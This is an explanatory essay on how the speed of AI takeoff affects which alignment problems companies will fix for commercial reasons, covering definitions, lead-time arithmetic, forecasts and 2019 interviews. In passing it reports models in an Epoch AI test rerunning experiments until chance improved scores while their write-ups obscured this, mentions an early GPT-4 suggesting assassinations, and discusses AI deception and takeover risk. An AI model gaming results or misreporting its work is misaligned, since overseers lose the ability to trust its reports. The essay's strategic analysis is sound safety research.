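# Takeoff speed and which AI alignment problems ordinary development will solve

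## What the rule of thumb says and where it comes from

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, including when nobody can check what it does. An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Some AI safety researchers link the two in a rule of thumb for choosing projects. They think that the more gradual the takeoff is, the more alignment problems companies and engineers will fix for ordinary commercial reasons, and the more safety researchers should look for problems that commercial work won't fix.

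Buck Shlegeris, who works at Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety lab, set out the rule in a short 2022 post, *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work*. The post explains what the rule implies for people deciding what to work on to reduce existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord had already linked takeoff speed to the timing of safety work in 2014, and several optimistic researchers said in interviews in 2019 that they expected developers to deal with many problems as they came up.

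### Alignment, takeoff and what "slow" means

*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) defines alignment as the extent to which an AI system acts as its developer intended. The developer's intentions usually overlap with what users want, but not always. OpenAI first trained GPT-4 to be as helpful as possible, and this early version tried to satisfy any request. When a tester posed as an anti-AI radical, the early version suggested assassinating leading figures in the field and named them. OpenAI then trained the model a second time to make it less harmful. Both rounds of training used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly.

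Guest and colleagues point out that the same techniques often make a system both safer and more useful. Developers already have strong reasons to make their systems useful, so the rule of thumb is plausible mostly because of this overlap. It is weakest where people can no longer tell good answers from bad ones, because customers then don't know to complain about the bad ones.

"Takeoff" is less clearly defined. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (Matthew Barnett, 2020) collects about a dozen meanings, two of which matter here. One is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's, which measures the time from the first roughly human-level system to one vastly more intelligent than all of humanity together. A takeoff is slow if this takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes, hours or days.

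Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, instead defines takeoff speed by economic growth. A takeoff is slow by this definition if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and fast otherwise. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. The world economy now grows at about 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years, so even a "slow" takeoff would bring the fastest global growth on record.

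These definitions cover different periods. Bostrom measures from the point when AI reaches human level, whereas Christiano's test concerns the period before the most explosive growth. The rule of thumb depends on the earlier period, because companies learn from the systems they already sell. AI could spread through the economy for years, with plenty of visible mishaps, and then go from human level to superintelligence in a month. In that case the labels don't help much, and what matters is how long developers have worked with weaker systems that fail in similar ways. Here, a slow (or gradual) takeoff means one in which people widely use powerful but not yet catastrophic AI for years before the most dangerous systems exist. A fast takeoff means one that lasts days to months, so that dangerous systems arrive when developers have little experience with weaker ones.

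*"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* objects to this vocabulary because newcomers hear "slow" and conclude that powerful AI is far away. A gradual takeoff could well end at an earlier date, since AI tools start speeding up AI development earlier. The essay recommends "smooth" and "sharp" instead.

In *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, Larsen proposes dropping the concept and instead discussing the time between particular milestones, such as the automation of coding and the automation of all AI research. Larsen finds Christiano's cut-off arbitrary. A more serious complaint is that people who say "slow takeoff" often assume other claims without stating them, such as that the public will have recognized the danger or that alignment will be much easier. The rule of thumb also links slow takeoff to a further claim of this kind. The link may be real, but showing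 that requires evidence about how developers behave, which a definition of "slow" can't provide.

### Shlegeris's argument

Shlegeris first asks whether AI will already be a very big deal just before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. In a fast takeoff, it won't be, and the risk that AI systems seize control will never look much more obvious than it did in 2022. Industry therefore has little reason to study that risk, and people worried about catastrophe do most of the alignment research. Like researchers in any normal field, they want a technical problem solved eventually, so they try to solve it.

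In a slow takeoff, many aspects of the alignment problem show up first in systems that are too weak to cause a catastrophe. Companies run into these problems and assign a lot of people to them. Safety researchers are then in what Shlegeris calls a "weird collaboration across time" with a much larger group, the AI researchers who will one day be in charge of aligning powerful systems. The worry is that those people won't be cautious enough in some respects or won't plan far enough ahead in others. Choosing a project now therefore requires predicting, in the post's words, "what things will be obvious to whom when".

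This changes how to judge a proposal. Suppose a researcher has a good idea for stopping chatbots from inventing sources. In a fast takeoff, the main question is whether the idea works. In a slow one, the researcher also has to ask whether a product team responding to customer complaints will have found something similar by the time it matters. If so, even a technically excellent project can be redundant.

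Shlegeris admits to having missed this for some time. Even after coming round to slow takeoff, Shlegeris had kept picturing research as if takeoff would be fast, and so had misread what other people thought they were doing. The example in the post concerns three methods that safety researchers had proposed for training and supervising advanced AI:

- In adversarial training, developers hunt for inputs that make a model misbehave and then train the model on them.
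- In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a human judge decides who won.
- In iterated amplification (IDA), a person answers a hard question with the help of several copies of a model, developers train a new model to reproduce the combined answer, and the cycle repeats with the new model.

Shlegeris once thought that only people preoccupied with alignment would come up with these ideas or use them. By 2022 the simple versions looked like things developers would do anyway. People who spend all day asking a model questions will naturally ask it to help evaluate the next model's answers, and setting one system against another is also a simple idea. The post sums this up as "IDA is futurism, not a proposal", a slogan its author called slightly exaggerated. Futurism here means working out what people will do regardless and where it will stop working, whereas a proposal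 is something they will do only if persuaded. On this account, Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, who developed amplification and debate, still get credit, but for thinking systematically about the natural limits of ordinary practice.

One commenter on another essay, *What misalignment looks like as capabilities scale*, expected the opposite. The commenter thought it reasonably likely that nobody would build amplification or debate, even in worlds where they could have saved us, because the engineering is hard.

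So far the prediction about simple versions has proved more accurate than the doubt. In June 2026 Irving told Tom Reed (2026), in an interview for the *80,000 Hours Podcast*, that the plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind for superintelligence all combine training the model's character, heavy monitoring and some version of scalable oversight. Scalable oversight refers to methods, including debate and amplification, for judging AI work that people cannot reliably check unaided. But Irving sees no strong argument that this combination will keep working once models surpass their supervisors. Shlegeris had allowed for this possibility, writing that it wasn't obvious whether developers would push the techniques to their limits.

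It is also hard to count this as a success for the rule because AI companies employ many safety researchers, and Irving himself used to be one at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The companies now plan to use scalable oversight, but we can't infer from this what they would have done without those researchers.

### Who already does alignment research?

In a comment on the post, David Krueger, a machine learning academic, objected to its account of fast takeoff. Krueger wrote that, by most reasonable definitions of alignment, people not especially worried about existential risk already did most of the research. Krueger also thought that even if takeover risk stayed as unobvious as ever, it would not follow that most of the work would be left to the people who worry about it.

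Whether the original claim is right depends on what counts as alignment research, as Krueger acknowledged. An engineer who stops a customer-service bot from making up refund policies is doing alignment work under the definition that Guest and colleagues use, since the bot now acts more as its developer intended. Somebody worried about superhuman AI might count only work that is likely to carry over to superhuman systems, or only work that people do with catastrophe in mind. The engineer's work would not count under either definition, and the original claim looks right again.

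In response to these restrictions, Krueger argued that it isn't obvious which methods will carry over, and that the safety community has in the past been too quick to dismiss approaches that look hacky. Krueger also argued that counting only research with the right motive makes the claim circular, which seems correct. The first argument is weaker, because one can be unsure which methods will carry over and still doubt that a fix for refund policies is among them.

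The objection only slightly weakens the advice for a slow takeoff. If people without safety motives already do most of the work, a safety researcher has even more reason to find out which problems those people will cover. This is also true in a fast takeoff.

### Three meanings of "by default"

Shlegeris asks which parts of the problem won't be "taken care of by default", but the post never defines that phrase precisely. It has at least three readings, so people who agree on all the facts can still give different answers.

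On the *strict* reading, a problem counts as solved by default if it would go away even if nobody did any work for the sake of safety. On the *commercial* reading, it counts if companies would solve it because doing so is profitable, using any existing methods, no matter who invented them. On the *marginal* reading, it counts if it would be solved without the one project under consideration, while everyone else carries on, including company safety teams, academics, nonprofits and governments.

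RLHF went a long way towards solving the problem of getting a language model to follow ordinary requests, where the user can easily recognise a good answer.

On the strict reading, this is a doubtful case. Safety-minded researchers did much of the early work on the method, including an influential paper in 2017. Product teams might have developed something similar without them, since asking people which of two answers they prefer isn't an unusual idea, but we can't know. The fix would most likely have come later, which may be too late in a short takeoff.

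On the commercial reading the answer is yes, after a delay, because companies could use the method to make better products once it was public. The commenter on *What misalignment looks like as capabilities scale* doubted that developers would solve the weakness of human supervision by default, since very few leading systems used RLHF even some years after the 2017 paper. Anyone applying the rule back then could reasonably have concluded that industry would not adopt RLHF. But by the time of GPT-4, it was central to OpenAI's flagship model.

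On the marginal reading, the answer is clearly yes. A researcher who asked a foundation in 2023 to fund work on making RLHF need slightly fewer human ratings was proposing work that well-funded companies had strong reasons to do themselves.

The commercial and marginal readings can also lead to different conclusions. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) examined leading companies' publications and incentives. It lists research on "model organisms" among the areas with few papers and little prospect of a strong shift in incentives. In this research, people deliberately build a model with a dangerous flaw in order to study it. Yet Anthropic's researchers pioneered this work, and the paper acknowledges that they may continue it despite the general incentives. A funder who considers only commercial incentives would therefore call the area neglected, while one who asks what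 would happen without a particular grant has to take into account the work Anthropic's team may do anyway.

Commercial motives also have a more general limit. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and many harms fall on third parties. Its example is a system that people use to make sexual images of someone without consent, which harms the victim at no financial cost to the developer. On the commercial reading, such a problem can go unfixed even when it is easy to see.

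The marginal reading is the right one for a decision about a single project, but its answers about individuals can't be combined into an answer about a group. Even if somebody else would do the work of any one person who left a field, the work might not get done if everyone left. Irving told Reed that if one safety researcher left an AI company for a government or a nonprofit, the company would probably make up for the loss to some degree, but that it would probably be bad if all of them left at once.

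Commercial value alone doesn't make a project pointless either. Guest and colleagues warn that public funders who support work that mainly makes AI more useful may just replace work developers would have done anyway, and they advise looking for a high ratio of risk reduction to usefulness. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano still defends working on useful problems. He argues that engineering experience with RLHF helps people implement later alignment methods, even very different ones, and that a safety community that avoided everything useful would struggle when it had to build something.

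### The judgements the rule requires

Anyone who wants to apply the rule to an actual project has to work through these questions:

1. How much time will the takeoff leave between a problem first costing developers something and the point at which nobody could undo a failure of that kind?
2. When developers see a problem, do they fix its cause or only patch the symptom?
3. Which problems will they probably fix without dedicated safety work, and which will they miss?
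4. Which problems have actually shrunk from one generation of models to the next?
5. Would somebody else do the same project anyway, and how soon?
6. Could solving the problem early do harm, for instance by making a risky system look ready for release?
7. What has to start now, and what can wait for better models and tools?
8. Given all that, how much weight can the rule bear?

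## How much time a given takeoff leaves for fixing a problem

People can agree that takeoff will be slow and still disagree about whether engineers will have time to fix a particular problem. This is partly because they measure speed in at least four ways: by the calendar, by how smooth progress is, by economic growth, and by how much human work AI could do. The same future can be slow on one measure and fast on another. None of the four shows how long developers will have to fix a given problem, which is what someone choosing a safety project needs to know.

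### Four measures of speed

The simplest measure is calendar time, which Bostrom uses to distinguish takeoffs that last minutes, months or decades. Smoothness is separate from speed, because each generation of AI may be only a little better than the one before while the generations still follow each other very quickly. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares this to Mount Everest. Any two points a millimetre apart on its face are at nearly the same height, but the face is still too steep to ski down safely.

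Smooth progress and calendar time help with different problems. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs the thinking behind OpenAI's strategy without fully endorsing it. It argues that developers will probably use each generation of AI to help align the next, which works better if the next isn't much more capable. This makes smooth progress valuable even when takeoff is fairly quick. But governments need time to draft, approve and implement rules, and smooth progress alone doesn't give them that time.

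Christiano's growth test, with its four-year doubling before a one-year doubling, is based on his expectation that somebody will have AI that can produce 50% annual growth before anyone has AI that can produce 100%, probably years before. However, Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI could also improve gradually and still fail the test. If AI is a tiny part of the economy until shortly before it becomes transformative, overall growth barely changes and then rises sharply. A commenter on the essay replied with a simple model in which AI can replace people completely, so total output is AI output plus human output.

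Suppose human output stays at 100 while AI output triples every year, going from about 1 to 4, 11, 33, 100 and 300. The economy doubles in the last of these years, from 200 to 400. Over the four years before that, it grows from 101 to 200, and a little ordinary growth in human output would make this a full doubling, so takeoff is slow by Christiano's test. But if AI output quadruples every year, the economy grows by only about half in the four years before its first one-year doubling, and takeoff is fast. The label depends on a fairly small difference in growth rates, and we can't tell from it when AI products start to fail in instructive ways.

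Tom Davidson measures takeoff speed by what AI could do rather than by how the economy responds. His measure is the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. He estimates this time from "effective compute", the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. His best guess in 2023 was that AI able to automate all the tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to automate 20%. If effective compute grows tenfold each year, that increase takes four years. It takes two years if the annual growth is a hundredfold, and nearly six if it is fivefold. Davidson thought growth would probably exceed fivefold and could reach a hundredfold, partly because AI would already be speeding up its own development.

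Assuming full automation becomes possible by 2100, Davidson put about a 25% chance on takeoff lasting less than a year, 50% on less than three years and 80% on less than ten. When he counted tasks in AI research instead of tasks in the whole economy, the chance of a takeoff shorter than three years fell to about 30%. He expects AI to automate AI research earlier than most other work, so a takeoff measured this way also starts earlier.

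Davidson also separates what AI could do from what people use it for. If AI is aligned, he expected its use to spread from 20% to more than 95% of economic tasks over roughly ten years, because organisations adopt technology slowly, workers resist and people are cautious about handing over decisions. This matters for the rule of thumb because customers can't complain about an AI system's work on a job that it could do but hasn't yet been given.

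### Kokotajlo's case against the growth measure

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, argues that economic growth is a poor guide to both the date and the speed of takeoff. He thinks the important date is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. This could come well before AI catches up with people or takes over anything, for example if a company has committed to a flawed safety method and no longer listens to critics.

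Economic growth and the point of no return both result from better AI, but they may depend on different abilities and follow after different delays. To speed up the whole economy, AI has to be cheap enough to replace many workers, and companies then have to build factories and displace established competitors. A single system that costs a million dollars a day could be far too expensive to replace many workers but well worth the price to a political faction that wants a brilliant strategist. Governments might also keep their best AI to themselves, in which case research could advance rapidly while growth statistics looked ordinary.

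Kokotajlo describes one future for each kind of mismatch. In the first, takeoff is fast by the growth test, but people have plenty of warning. Companies take years to deploy new AI, so the economy hardly speeds up before the point of no return, though profitable products and visible failures have alarmed everyone by then. Growth later jumps from 3% to 300% a year. In the second, takeoff is slow by the growth test, but almost nobody has time to learn anything. A government requisitions the country's big computing centres and trains a human-level system that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The system soon outmanoeuvres its opponents, but it is too expensive to transform the economy quickly, so output doubles over four years before it doubles in a single year.

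Kokotajlo also appeals to history. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world growth didn't pick up much until the nineteenth century. One commenter replied that Britain's population grew by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500 and by 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700. The later rate was already very fast by earlier standards, the commenter argued, so anyone watching the leading countries would have seen the change coming. Kokotajlo accepted that the example supported him less than he had thought, but the argument about different abilities and delays doesn't depend on it.

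Kokotajlo proposes instead calling takeoff slow to the extent that five conditions hold before the first possible point of no return: smaller failures have given warning, the important AI systems differ from each other, many people are worried, several projects share the lead, and the world has already become strange. These are sensible things to care about, but the definition can't be used to test the rule of thumb because it makes warning and public concern part of what "slow" means. The dispute over the rule is about whether extra time produces them.

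### Lead time

The more useful quantity is lead time, the time between when a problem first causes trouble for developers and when a failure of that kind could not be undone. Lead time differs from problem to problem. Chatbots that invent sources have embarrassed companies since at least 2023, years before anyone had AI that could cause a catastrophe. A problem that arises only in systems with long-term goals of their own can't cause trouble until such systems exist, so its lead time could be very short in the same takeoff.

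A developer has to do several things within the lead time, and some of them can't overlap. Suppose, for illustration, that a company takes 3 months to notice a problem and recognise it as more than a run of odd complaints. Research then takes 18 months, because each experiment depends on the results of the last. Getting the solution into the product takes another 6. The total is 27 months, so a lead time of 48 months leaves 21 to spare. With a lead time of 12 months, the research is only half finished when time runs out.

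Hiring more people doesn't necessarily help, because they can run more experiments at once but still have to wait for results that later experiments depend on. Adopting a fix can also be slow. Rohin Shah, who heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in December 2025 that a model such as Gemini has to satisfy perhaps a hundred requirements, and that a change meant to improve safety can unexpectedly interfere with the others. Filters outside the model are much easier to update, but they can't solve every problem. The 6 months in the illustration might therefore be a few weeks for a filter and much longer for a change in training.

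Now suppose that AI speeds up both capability progress and research on the problem by the same factor. It is tempting to think that nothing changes, because safety keeps pace with capabilities. But noticing and adoption still take 9 months between them if customers, managers and product teams work at their old speed. The illustration then comes out as follows, in months:

| Speed-up | Lead time | Noticing and adoption | Research | Total needed | Time to spare |
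|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 48 | 9 | 18 | 27 | 21 |
| 2 times | 24 | 9 | 9 | 18 | 6 |
| 3 times | 16 | 9 | 6 | 15 | 1 |
| 4 times | 12 | 9 | 4.5 | 13.5 | −1.5 |
| 10 times | 4.8 | 9 | 1.8 | 10.8 | −6 |

In general, if L is the original lead time, R the research time, F the time for steps that don't speed up and s the speed-up, the developer finishes in time when F + R/s is no more than L/s. So s can be at most (L − R)/F, which here is 30/9, or about 3.3. At a speed-up of ten, even instant research would be too late. If the original lead time is only 12 months, no shared speed-up is enough, because the research alone takes longer than that.

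If a solution also needs a law that takes 12 months to pass, and nobody can start on it until the research is done, the fixed steps take 21 months instead of 9, and the developer can cope with a speed-up of only about 1.4. Shah expects a similar gap between research and governance. He told Wiblin that AI will probably accelerate safety research about as much as capabilities research, provided companies spend the computing power on it, but that governance requires different skills and the people who do it may not want to use AI.

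The assumption that both kinds of research speed up equally is also doubtful. If capability progress doubles in speed and research on the problem doesn't speed up at all, the developer needs 27 months and has 24. Shah expects a roughly equal speed-up because much practical alignment work resembles ordinary machine learning, in that researchers look at what goes wrong, forecast what will go wrong in the next few models, and run experiments. This seems right for problems with a clear measure of success, but it is less clear for deciding which safety research is worth doing. Anthropic researchers built a benchmark from 92 pairs of safety research proposals, and they estimate that human researchers agree with its labels only 77% of the time. Such disagreement makes it hard to train or check an AI on these judgements.

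A month late in a takeoff may, however, be more useful than a month before it, because researchers can experiment on powerful systems instead of guessing about them. This is part of the case in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff*. Such experiments would shorten the research step, but they wouldn't help much if a company needs six months to change its product.

### What tests of AI research show

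The size of the speed-up will depend partly on how well AI can do AI research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured one part of this, the ability to choose experiments and learn from them. It gave models eight research tasks, such as selecting training data or making a model resist adversarial prompts. The model being tested only described experiments, and a separate coding agent, the same in every run, carried them out. Each attempt had up to 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip. The study compared the models with the best attempt on each task by any of 24 human experts, who worked under the same limits.

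Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that the experts needed 2.3 times as much computing as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The models' efficiency by this measure doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every 3 months since. The quality of their final results has doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period.

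The measure suits the lead-time calculation because it concerns experiments done in sequence. A model with twice the efficiency reaches the same result in half the time on the same hardware. But the tasks came with quick, reliable scores. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, although the drop wasn't statistically significant with so few tasks. A safety problem without a good measure of success may be more like the tasks with hidden scoring.

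None of the 540 classified model submissions contained a component that was new to the literature, but neither did any of the human experts' submissions. The tasks may not call for invention, which makes the result weaker evidence against the models. The tasks also don't test the choice of research question. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that in political science, the newest models design better studies than those in a leading scholar's published work but mostly fail to pick better questions.

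When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, the median date for superintelligence moved about 19 months earlier, from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast, because it assumes the trend will continue and carry over to research at a much larger scale. Even so, a shift that large would cut the 48 months in the illustration to 29, barely more than the 27 the developer needs without any help from AI.

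Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, tested invention more directly. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment that gave two models 3,000 hours of chip time each to devise a new training technique. It compared their results with a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol, apparently by copying older methods, achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for slower training. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced better scores, and their write-ups obscured this.

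This was a single task, and Owen and Bye stress that progress has been exceptionally fast. If the result is typical, though, work on problems that need a new idea won't yet speed up as much as work on problems that need a lot of tuning. The misleading write-ups mean that the calculation also has to include time for checking results. As long as a person does the checking, it is another step that doesn't speed up, along with noticing and adoption.

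METR, an independent evaluation organisation, spent three months at Anthropic and concluded in November 2026 that the company was making progress on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) reports this along with Anthropic's own figure that Claude "leads" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. In the illustration, a doubling still leaves the developer 6 months to spare. But METR's finding covers only well-scoped tasks, and we don't know whether safety research or product changes at Anthropic sped up as much.

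Other work has changed less. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) tested six leading models on tasks from Epoch AI's everyday work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. If AI is better at research than at ordinary office work, capabilities could speed up while noticing and adoption stay slow, which is the bad case in the table.

### Forecasts of an intelligence explosion

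In an intelligence explosion, AI improves AI so effectively that progress becomes far faster. Shah expects one eventually, but thinks the full explosion will probably come years after the first automated AI researchers. He distinguishes AI as a tool, which makes human researchers more productive, from AI as a population of new researchers that anyone can copy. Only the second would change the pattern of growth. Chip designers switched from drawing circuits by hand to using software, for example, and that tool didn't cause an explosion. He also expects the first automated researchers to be expensive and inefficient.

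Shah thinks progress will stay smooth relative to the computing power and labour that go into it, even if it becomes very fast in calendar time. He could point to benchmark scores that had improved steadily since 2020. But he spoke on December 4, 2025, a week before the release of GPT-5.2, where Jaffe and Sherburn place the break in their trend. Their result makes the steady record he relied on less reassuring about lead times, though it doesn't refute him, since it concerns one skill and a faster trend can still be smooth.

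Toby Ord is more doubtful that self-improvement will cause an explosion at all. In July 2026 he told Wiblin that much depends on whether progress comes mainly from many small improvements, which current models may manage, or from rare creative ideas, which they haven't shown they can produce. His median date is 2038 for AI that could take over the world if it wanted to and that at least doubles the pace of science and technology. He calls this the deadline for alignment, but he can't rule out that such AI arrives within nine months.

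Ord adds that a superintelligent system might start out like a brilliant graduate who lacks the experience to run a large company. He guesses that reaching senior-level performance could take from six months to 20 years, depending on the job. This would delay AI's effect on the economy, but I don't think all of that delay counts as extra lead time. Kokotajlo's argument applies here too, since a system may not need to be a good chief executive to do irreversible damage.

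By contrast, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has shortened his timelines. Early in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He changed his mind mainly because an AI system solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours, even though, as Ord had pointed out, there is little sign that current systems can ask profound new questions. Patel thinks AI research needs such questions even less than mathematics does, because companies mostly care whether a method works. He grants in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) that models' weak ability to learn on the job still limits their productivity.

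The AI researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. That is ten years later than Patel's forecast, but the two aren't directly comparable, because full automation includes physical work and Patel's forecast concerns expertise. The time to fix a problem in AI research could run out long before robots can do every job.

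According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano now gives a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. World output hasn't come close to doubling in four years, so if explosive growth followed, this would be a fast takeoff by Christiano's own growth test, which helped to define slow takeoff. Developers would have had several years to work on invented sources, but perhaps only months to work on problems that first appear in the final generation of models.

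If a company first runs into a problem in December 2026 and nothing shortens the illustrative 27 months, it finishes fixing the problem in March 2029. Erdil's estimate gives about an 80% chance that no explosion happens before 2029, and Kokotajlo's gives less than 50%. If the company has already noticed the problem and done a year of the research, it needs only 12 more months, and Christiano's estimate gives it about a two-in-three chance of finishing before superintelligence arrives.

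## Whether developers fix the problems they can see

The lead-time calculation assumes that a developer notices the problem, pays for the research and puts the result into its product. The rule of thumb also requires the solution to keep working as models improve. If any of these conditions fails, developers won't solve the problem even with the extra time a slow takeoff gives them.

### From a failure to a lasting fix

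For ordinary development to solve a problem, six things have to happen:

1. A system too weak to cause a catastrophe fails in a way that stronger systems would too.
2. Somebody notices the failure and recognises what kind of problem it is.
3. The failure costs the developer enough to make a fix worth paying for.
4. Engineers find a fix.
5. The developer deploys it.
6. The fix still works on stronger systems.

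The whole sequence can be unlikely even when every step is likely. Suppose each of the six steps has a 90% chance of happening once the earlier ones have. The chance of all six is then 0.9⁶, or about 53%. A slow takeoff helps because a developer that fails can try again. Three independent attempts, each with a 53% chance of success, would give about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once.

But the attempts aren't independent if they all fail at the same step. When nobody can see a problem, a second or third attempt doesn't help. Much of the disagreement about the rule is over how many problems nobody can see.

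### The optimists of 2019

In 2019 the research group AI Impacts interviewed five researchers who were relatively optimistic about AI safety: Shah, Christiano, the AI researcher Adam Gleave, the economist Robin Hanson and the computer scientist Ernest Davis. According to *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* (Bergal, 2020), all five seemed to expect AI to develop without a sudden jump in ability. Shah, Christiano and Gleave also said they were optimistic partly because people would fix problems as they came up.

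Shah relied the most on developers fixing the problems they can see. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, he argued that in a gradual takeoff, AI systems will fail in ways that don't cause extinction before they fail in ways that do. He expected researchers to learn from the early failures instead of hacking around them and redeploying. His example was fairness. Somebody noticed that AI systems weren't particularly fair, and a great deal of research on fairness followed. Developers kept the systems in use in the meantime, which Shah thought was right because the benefits outweighed the harm.

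Shah expected similar warning of deception, which he thought almost any extinction scenario would involve. He would be surprised if an AI system deceived people when it mattered most and nobody had ever caught a weaker system hiding something. He also expected developers to be careful, since extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else. A developer that goes slightly faster than a rival gains a little power but slightly raises the risk of killing everyone, including the developer, which is a bad trade. This argument only works if developers believe in the risk. When Shah summarised the interviews some months later, he wrote that he would worry more if the risk were real but not everyone agreed on that by the time powerful AI existed.

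Gleave thought that most AI researchers saw safety work as premature, and that hundreds of times more people would work on it when advanced AI was closer. He expected commercial products to force some of this work. For example, developers were already finding that they couldn't write down exactly what they wanted an AI system to do, and were turning to methods in which it imitates people. But he also thought researchers had become obsessed with flashy results and would neglect reliability until they faced "really strong external or commercial pressures". He said self-driving cars had a reasonably good safety record, but their risks were very obvious. Gleave's optimism therefore depends heavily on failures harming the developer, and it gives little reason to expect developers to fix problems that don't harm them.

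Christiano described a common view in machine learning that people will try many things to make AI do what they want, hit some problems and probably solve them. He thought the most important question dividing optimists from pessimists was probably how far this view is right. According to Shah's summary, he estimated that AI risk reduces the expected value of the future by roughly 10%, and that a concerted effort could halve the loss. Commenters on the summary pointed out that this is different from a 10% probability of disaster, because the argument behind the estimate gives more weight to futures that contain more value.

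Hanson's case depended less on diligent developers. He thought powerful AI was probably centuries away and that safety work achieves much more once the problem is clear or there is a concrete design. Until then, he thought perhaps a hundred people should monitor the problem. In his view, the original argument for starting early assumed a takeoff so sudden that nobody could do much after it began. His timeline now looks badly wrong, but he could still be right about when safety work is most productive.

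Bergal noticed that much of this reasoning wasn't technical. Economists or sociologists might be better able than safety researchers to say whether AI researchers stop to repair a broken system or hack around the fault. We can also partly answer this question by watching what companies do.

### What Shah's 90% was conditional on

*Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism* (Bergal, 2019), AI Impacts' short write-up of the Shah interview, gives his estimate as a 90% chance that AI systems will be safe "without additional intervention". In the transcript, Shah imagines that the AI safety field has vanished but its existing work remains, along with conscientious AI researchers who were not influenced by the movements that shaped the field. He expects those researchers to notice failures and correct them.

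He was counting only extinction caused by AI systems that work against people in pursuit of other goals, not other existential risks from AI. He gave the number before adjusting for what other researchers thought, and said that 90% felt "way too confident".

The imagined situation doesn't match any of the three readings of "by default". It removes the whole safety field, whereas the marginal reading removes only one project. Unlike the strict reading, it keeps people who might work on safety for its own sake, and unlike the commercial reading, it doesn't require their work to make money. So Shah's estimate doesn't imply that a particular safety project has a 90% chance of being unnecessary.

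The 90% also covers the possibility of a fast takeoff. If AI went from below human level to vastly superhuman within a week, Shah put the chance of doom at about 70%, maybe more, although he stressed that he was confused about what such a world would look like. A takeoff like that, with probability p, adds at least 0.7p to the total risk. For the total to be 10%, p can't be more than one in seven, even if a gradual takeoff carries no risk. If p is 10%, fast takeoffs account for 7 of the 10 percentage points. The other 3 are spread over the remaining 90% of cases, so the risk in a gradual takeoff is about 3%.

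Shah's guesses were too rough to support this much precision, but the arithmetic shows how much his optimism depended on a gradual takeoff. Someone who accepted his 70% but used Christiano's one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff would put the total risk at 23% or more. The comparison is loose, because a takeoff can last much longer than a week and still count as fast under Christiano's growth test.

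### Problems that users can't see

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, doubts that anyone will notice the most important failures. He argues that training removes only the problems people can see. Training may also create hidden problems, since a system with a hidden fault scores better than one with an obvious fault.

One of his examples is a news feed. If a company trains a feed to show people what they click on, posts that bore them soon disappear. But the feed might also slowly distort their beliefs about the world. Users who don't notice won't complain, so nothing in the training discourages the distortion, and if distorted beliefs lead to more clicks, training makes it worse.

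Shlegeris replied that users do notice when a product is slightly misaligned. This seems right for many uses of AI. A customer who pays for code soon finds out if it doesn't work, and can switch to a competitor. It is less convincing for a research report with a subtle error, which the customer may never find. News feeds are somewhere in between. People have complained about them for years, so some of their faults are visible, but a company loses little from complaints if the same people keep scrolling. In that case users have noticed the problem, but the next step in the sequence doesn't follow.

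Wentworth's other example is the portable air conditioner with one hose. It blows hot air out of the window, and warm outdoor air leaks in to replace it. A two-hose machine avoids this by drawing the air it expels from outdoors. Yet buyers feel the cold air in front of the one-hose machine and give it excellent ratings, mostly without mentioning the leak. Wentworth argues that even thousands of customers over many years may not discover a basic flaw. Some buyers, though, may know about the leak and prefer a cheaper machine.

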